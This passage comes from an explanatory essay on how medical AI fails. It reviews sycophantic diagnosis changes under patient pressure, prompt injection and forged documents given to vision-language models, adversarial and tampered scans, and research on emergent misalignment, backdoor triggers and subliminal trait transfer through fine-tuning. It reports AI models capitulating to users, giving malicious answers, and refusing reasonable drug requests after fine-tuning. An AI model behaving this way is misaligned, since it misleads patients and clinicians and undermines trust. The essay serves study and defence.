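Newer models resist this pressure better, but not completely. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a case and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns, without reporting any new symptoms. The wrong diagnosis was sometimes plausible and sometimes a disease the researchers had invented.

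| Model | Switched to the invented disease | Changed its first choice when the patient's idea was plausible | Accuracy lost on exam-style cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 29.5% | About 12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 41.5% | About 12 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 26.2% | 48.3% | 17.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 79.2% | 31.9 points |

The models often switched to a third diagnosis that neither they nor the patient had favoured at first. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's plausible suggestion in only 15.7% of conversations, much less often than it changed its first choice. A test that counted only agreement with the patient would have missed most of the changes in diagnosis.

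The patient didn't even have to name a disease. When the patient merely expressed doubt, the models changed their first choice in 65% of conversations on average. Doubt alone rarely justifies this. Suppose a diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right, and patients object to 30% of right diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the diagnosis is right becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.6}\approx0.82$$

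A well-calibrated model would become slightly less confident after an objection but keep its diagnosis. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, the models often changed even the diagnoses they had given the highest confidence. The rate ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma to 93.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The figures for changed diagnoses somewhat exaggerate the harm, because most of the cases came from a difficult collection on which the models were often already wrong, and abandoning a wrong diagnosis does no damage. The loss of accuracy is a fairer measure, and at 12 points it is still serious.

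The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many people leave on. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models resist pressure better, but that reasoning can make models less resistant when the user claims authority, because the model may justify the wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues attribute sycophancy largely to the later training that makes models helpful. If they are right, sycophancy is little evidence of the effects of learning from books and websites. It is still a disadvantage of chatbots compared with scan classifiers, which a patient cannot pressure through conversation.

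### Whether images make a language model harder to mislead

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) mentions LeCun's view that a physical presence and a world model would improve AI systems, and suggests that real-world experience might make them less naive. Vision-language models allow a limited test of this idea. If access to measurements protects a model from false inputs, a scan that remains available to the model should help it keep a correct answer.

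*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 400 yes-or-no questions about scans, such as whether both kidneys were visible. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, usually at the first objection, even though the scan was available throughout.

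In half of the conversations, the user also supplied a forged prescription that stated the wrong answer. Under one script, the forgery raised the share of correct answers abandoned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. Under another, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%.

Qwen3-VL-8B may have used the scan more when it also had the forged prescription. When its first answer was wrong and the user insisted on that answer, the model switched to the correct one 47% of the time without the prescription and 70% of the time with it.

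A model could recognise the problem with the prescription and still adopt its answer. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the document as evidence while it still had the right answer, and in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will disregard a document it has called unreliable.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't run the same questions with written descriptions in place of the scans, so we can't tell from their test whether the images helped a little. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B resisted pressure better than Gemma 3 27B, the general model from the same base. Ahmed and colleagues' test weakens this encouraging result, because the smaller MedGemma-4B abandoned 99.6% of its correct answers about scans. Medical training is evidently not enough by itself to make a model resist pressure.

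There is more direct evidence that images give attackers an extra route. In Zhang and colleagues' surgical test, false text in the video did about as much damage as false text in the prompt. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that altered images could make vision-language models produce harmful text that written attacks at the time mostly failed to elicit. An image also gives a model something to check a false claim against, but so far models have made poor use of it.

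### Altered pixels and altered scans

Models without language have a weakness of their own. In 2019 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* that changes invisible to a person could reverse a medical image classifier's answer. In their example, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a mole as benign, but labelled the altered photograph malignant with great confidence.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many pixels. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. If each change moves the classifier's internal score by 0.0001 in the same direction, the score moves by about 5 in total. In the pneumonia formula given earlier, raising the score from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the probability from 8% to 92%. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its small influences mostly cancel out.

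Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues went further the same year and changed the anatomy shown in CT scans of lungs by adding or removing tumours. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. After learning of the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The altered scans also misled a computer screening tool.

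Later work found the same weakness in models that read other kinds of scan. In 2021 Qianwei Zhou and colleagues reported that altered mammograms misled a breast cancer model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. But in 2022 Narmin Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that transformers trained on pathology slides were far less sensitive to small pixel changes than older image networks that were about equally accurate.

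Learning from measurements doesn't protect a model from false measurements. Altering pixels to reverse a classifier's answer takes technical skill and usually some knowledge of the model, while anyone can write a misleading sentence. Vision-language models are exposed to both kinds of attack.

### Sensors that report normal conditions

Stuxnet, a computer program discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The security consultant Ralph Langner found that part of it recorded the plant's sensor readings during normal operation, then replayed them while the centrifuges ran under damaging conditions. The control system and its operators therefore received false readings that indicated normal operation.

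A model trained on the plant's sensors would probably not have detected the replayed readings, because they were real readings from normal operation and would have been close to its predictions. The readings would also have misled a planner like the one LeCun proposes.

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a check for replayed sensor readings. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, and software tests whether the readings respond to them. Suppose a controller randomly raises or lowers a pump's speed slightly 20 times, and the pressure should follow each time. An old recording would have about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in $2^{20}$) of matching all 20 changes.

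Real sensors are noisy, so the check may need more random changes to give a reliable result, and these changes make the plant run slightly less well. The check also fails if the attacker can see the changes and calculate how the sensors should respond.

A language model connected to the same sensors would do no better. If it also received a mechanic's report of strange noises, it might detect that the report contradicted the readings, but somebody could plant instructions to the model in such a report.

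### How well the defences work

Prompt-based defences have given uneven results. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to behave ethically, had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer, and combined the two methods. None of these defences worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for a hospital.

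A prompt that helps one model can make another perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about clips with a false caption, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, but o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. Ahmed and colleagues added a notice that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. Under one script, without the prescription, the notice reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 91.1% to 98.1%.

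Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, changed the model's internal calculations instead. Their defence against user pressure has the form

$$h'=h+a\,g\,d$$

where $h$ is part of the model's internal state and $d$ is a direction that separates steadfast answers from sycophantic ones. A detector sets $g$ between 0 and 1 according to how much pressure the user's latest message contains, and $a$ sets the overall strength. If the detector finds no pressure, $g$ is 0 and the model works as usual.

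Without this defence, a version of MedGemma with 4 billion weights gave in to the user in 570 of 600 conversations. With it, the model lasted longer in 551 of those 570. This is a large improvement, but the model may still have given up the right answer later in those conversations. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give their customers.

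David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that developers assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Filters that block known phrases are weak because attackers can always reword an attack. Using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do is safer. One simple rule is to give the model no more authority than the person whose text it is reading. A hospital's AI assistant could then summarise a letter from an unknown sender but couldn't order drugs while doing so.

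Restrictions of this kind work less well when the output itself can cause harm. A false "no tumour" can harm a patient even if the model can do nothing except write reports. A hospital could also run a scan classifier that takes no instructions, and ask a radiologist to look whenever it disagrees with the vision-language model. Hidden text would probably have little effect on the classifier, so a disagreement could reveal the attack. But if somebody had altered how the tumour appears in the scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did, both systems might give the same wrong answer. The hospital would then need a way to confirm that the scan hadn't changed since it left the machine.

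## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, whereas a false letter or an altered scan affects the model's answers only while it is in the input. When a hospital or company fine-tunes a general model for one job, the training can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' models, fine-tuned to reject false requests about drugs, also began to reject reasonable ones, and an experiment with computer code had much stranger side effects.

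### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in an experiment they first posted in February 2025 and *Nature* published in January 2026. Each task paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with a program that had a security flaw, and nothing in the text mentioned the flaw. Mew reports in *EXPERT REACTION* that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

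Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* reports that when the researchers asked for help with a tiresome husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Other answers praised the Nazis or said humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against human values or the developers' intentions.

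The 20% comes from a small set of selected questions, and on a larger set the rate was 5.9%. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also showed the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates depend heavily on the questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the threshold for calling an answer harmful. They tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

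*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise in control experiments where models were fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. It seems to matter whether a well-meaning programmer would have written the flaw in reply to that request. Betley and colleagues also compared their models with "jailbroken" ones, fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The jailbroken models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so training on insecure code had done more than stop the models refusing.

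Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. The medical result is more worrying for hospitals than the code result, because they have little reason to fine-tune a model on code.

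### Harmless facts with strange results

Harmless fine-tuning data can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes the summary of a later paper in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

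In another experiment, the researchers wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). Each answer was harmless and fitted many other people, so there would be no basis for a filter that checks one item at a time to reject any of them. A model fine-tuned on all 90 adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

They also built a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger. They fine-tuned a model on kindly goals that matched those of the good robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, it switched to the murderous goals of the robot in the first film. The model made this connection from what it had already learned about the films, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents had to include both the trigger and the behaviour.

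### Why one kind of mistake spreads

The leading explanation is that human text contains many kinds of character, and a language model learns to imitate them all. A simplified way to write this is to treat the model's answers as a weighted mixture:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

where $p_k$ is how character $k$ would answer and $w_k$ is that character's weight. Fine-tuning can make an answer more probable by increasing the weights of the characters most likely to give it. If training followed the rules of probability exactly, each example would change the odds between a malicious character and a helpful one as follows:

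$$\frac{w_{\text{mal}}}{w_{\text{help}}}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{w_{\text{mal}}}{w_{\text{help}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{mal}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{p_{\text{help}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}$$

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a helpful one to leave a security flaw without mentioning it. After three examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for insecure code to show a class, both programmers would be equally likely to write it, so the odds would not change. In the Hitler experiment, an answer of "Wagner" might be only twice as likely from Hitler as from someone else, but 20 independent clues of that strength multiply the odds by about a million.

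Real fine-tuning is messier. By this calculation 6,000 examples should have left nothing of the helpful character, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions normally.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate directions, or features, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded which of its 2.1 million features became more active after harmful fine-tuning. To test the leading candidates, they added them to the original model's internal state or subtracted them from the fine-tuned model's, and observed how the answers changed.

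Ten features affected misalignment most strongly. The most effective, called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. Because changing the feature changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

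Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects besides code, with 6,000 examples in each. Wrong advice caused misalignment in every subject, from law to car maintenance, while correct advice did not. A model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

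A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after harmful fine-tuning as the safety-trained version, so the fine-tuning doesn't merely wear away the safety training that LeCun considers a flimsy form of protection. The team also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it can't carry much information about how a villain talks, and the model must have learned most of that in its earlier training. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

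In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but a feature may respond to such stories without having been learned from them. Testing whether such text shapes a model's character would require training models with and without it.

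### Changing what the text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for text about AI. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text. Another received web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which discarded about 9% of the documents. The last two received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

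The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a typical scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

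| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that the content of text affects a model's character. The models had the same design and training method, and the largest difference between them, 42 percentage points, came from about 1% of their text. The difference also appeared in situations that the added documents hadn't covered.

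The evidence that stories of bad AI make a model behave worse is much weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 51% could reflect no preference rather than a preference for misbehaving. Adding the stories also made no difference in the other situations. After all four models had the same later training as assistants, the one trained with those stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it.

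The benefit of the good examples lasted better. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the trained assistant chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if its training text had included documents about well-behaved AI, and 34% if it had included only ordinary text. The added documents lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. However, the models were small and chose between two written options, so the results may not predict how a leading model acts when it can use software tools.

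The finding depends on the content of the text, so it wouldn't apply to every kind. The text files about computing clusters that Akhauri and colleagues used contain no villains, so there is no malicious character for fine-tuning to strengthen.

### Detecting and reversing the change

If fine-tuning works mainly by strengthening a character the model already has, a little good data might weaken that character again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which had nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

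The model retrained on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and on a wider range of tests some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. Unrelated good examples evidently suppress the model's harmful persona more than they correct the habit of writing insecure code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether recovery is so quick. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. If the good examples happen to be short, a model may learn to give short answers, which leave less room for anything harmful. A developer who has kept the original weights can fix the problem more reliably by discarding the fine-tuned version and starting again with better data.

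Catching the problem during fine-tuning would be safer still. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong examples in different proportions. Misalignment showed up in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code. But the toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the tests still showed no misalignment. Monitoring it could therefore give an early warning, if the developer knows which feature to watch.

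All of these wrong answers were synthetic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned at the start. A few honest mistakes in a company's maintenance records are probably less risky than these experiments suggest.

### Traits passed through numbers and noise

Characters in human text can't explain every unexpected effect of fine-tuning. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, they gave GPT-4.1 a fondness for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone.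 This "student" named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose "teacher" had no favourite.

Student models fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned teacher model encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The traits passed mainly between models derived from the same base model, so the numbers apparently didn't encode the traits in a way that any model could learn.

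#### A digit classifier trained on noise

The same thing happens in a network that has never been trained on language. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and some spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits in the usual way, while the student trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 75.16% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. This worked only if both networks started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, the student scored 9.52%, about what guessing would give.

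A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let $d$ be the change in the teacher's weights as it learned the digits. For small changes, this alters the spare outputs by $Jd$, where $J$ records how much each output depends on each weight. A student that still has the original weights can reduce its squared error on the spare outputs by taking the step

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^\top J\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

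where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The second expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the direction the teacher took.

Suppose the teacher has two weights, learning the digits changed them by $d=(3,1)$, and one spare output is their sum. That output rose by 4. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to match this output, one step with learning rate $\eta=0.1$ changes its weights by $(0.4,0.4)$, which brings both closer to the teacher's. If the student had started from other random weights, most of the difference between the two outputs would come from the different start, and reducing that difference would teach the student nothing about digits.

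Training takes many steps, and the approximation gets worse as the weights change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the explanation still holds over many steps by repeating the digit experiment 100 times. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy on digits, with single runs between 26% and 76%. About 78% of the training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each step, the students matched the spare outputs as well as before, but their digit accuracy fell to 10.14%.

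#### How far this goes in language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal state, which also slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student model with the same weights can match those numbers by learning the same shift, so it also learns to love cats. In a different model, the shift towards cats affects the numbers differently, so the student doesn't acquire the trait.

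The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only small added modules, and only if these were neither too small nor too large. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when given the same standing instructions as in training, and 12.9% when given none. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply to the GPT-4.1 result.

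The digit classifiers don't use LoRA, so this objection doesn't apply to them. They show that hidden transfer between related networks does not require text. But the student gained a skill at reading digits, which doesn't show that an image model can acquire a malicious character. Zoobot, the galaxy model trained on Qwen's answers, doesn't meet the shared-start condition. The two models have different designs and no common starting weights, so Zoobot could pick up Qwen's mistakes about spirals but probably not its hidden traits.

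### Fine-tuning on pictures of faces

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models that accept images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. They kept the worst of three answers to each question, so the scores measure how harmful the worst answers were, not the percentage of answers that were harmful.

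The average score on questions with everyday pictures rose from 1.37 to 70.71. The fine-tuned model scored 41.19 on questions without pictures. Gulati and Raval infer that text-only safety tests can underestimate the damage, which seems right. But the difference may be because every training example included a picture, so the questions with pictures were more like the training data. The racist content was in the written answers, and the researchers didn't train a model on the same text without the pictures of faces, so the pictures may have contributed nothing to the misalignment.

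The paper also reports that 10% harmful data was enough to raise the score to 39.12. That figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a model with smaller added modules and 100% harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data and subtracting the harmful direction from the internal state both reduced the misalignment, but neither eliminated it.

### What fine-tuning does to a scan model

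Fine-tuning can also damage a model trained on medical scans or galaxy data, though the damage takes a different form. Suppose a hospital has a model that recognises fourteen lung diseases and fine-tunes it on pneumonia alone. The training changes weights that the model also uses to recognise the other thirteen diseases. The loss doesn't penalise errors on those diseases, so the model can get worse at recognising them, which researchers call forgetting.

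The new data can also introduce a bias that makes the model less accurate at other hospitals, as happened when Zech and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of everyday photographs to detect pneumonia. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues described a more general problem, that fine-tuning can distort features a network learned earlier and make it less accurate on unfamiliar data. Developers can limit this by freezing most of the network, as Zoobot's developers did while it learned from Qwen.

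If someone fine-tuned the pneumonia network on reversed labels, it would classify sick patients as healthy, but it couldn't give harmful advice such as recommending antifreeze, because its only output is a probability. This safety advantage comes from the narrow output, so a text classifier that returns one of a few fault codes has it too. A robot controller trained on internet video might not, since video, like text, shows people behaving badly.

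A scan model with many outputs could still have a milder version of the problem. Its labels come from the reports of many radiologists, some more careful than others, so it may have learned their diagnostic habits much as a language model learns characters. Fine-tuning it on a careless radiologist's pneumonia labels might then make it miss tumours as well. This is speculation, but a hospital could test it by fine-tuning a copy to overlook one disease and measuring how well it detects the others.

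Such a change would also be harder to notice than the one Betley reported, because a model that misses a few more tumours than before still produces normal-looking reports, while a chatbot's praise of the Nazis is obviously wrong to anyone who reads it. After fine-tuning a scan model for one disease, a hospital should therefore test it again on all the others.
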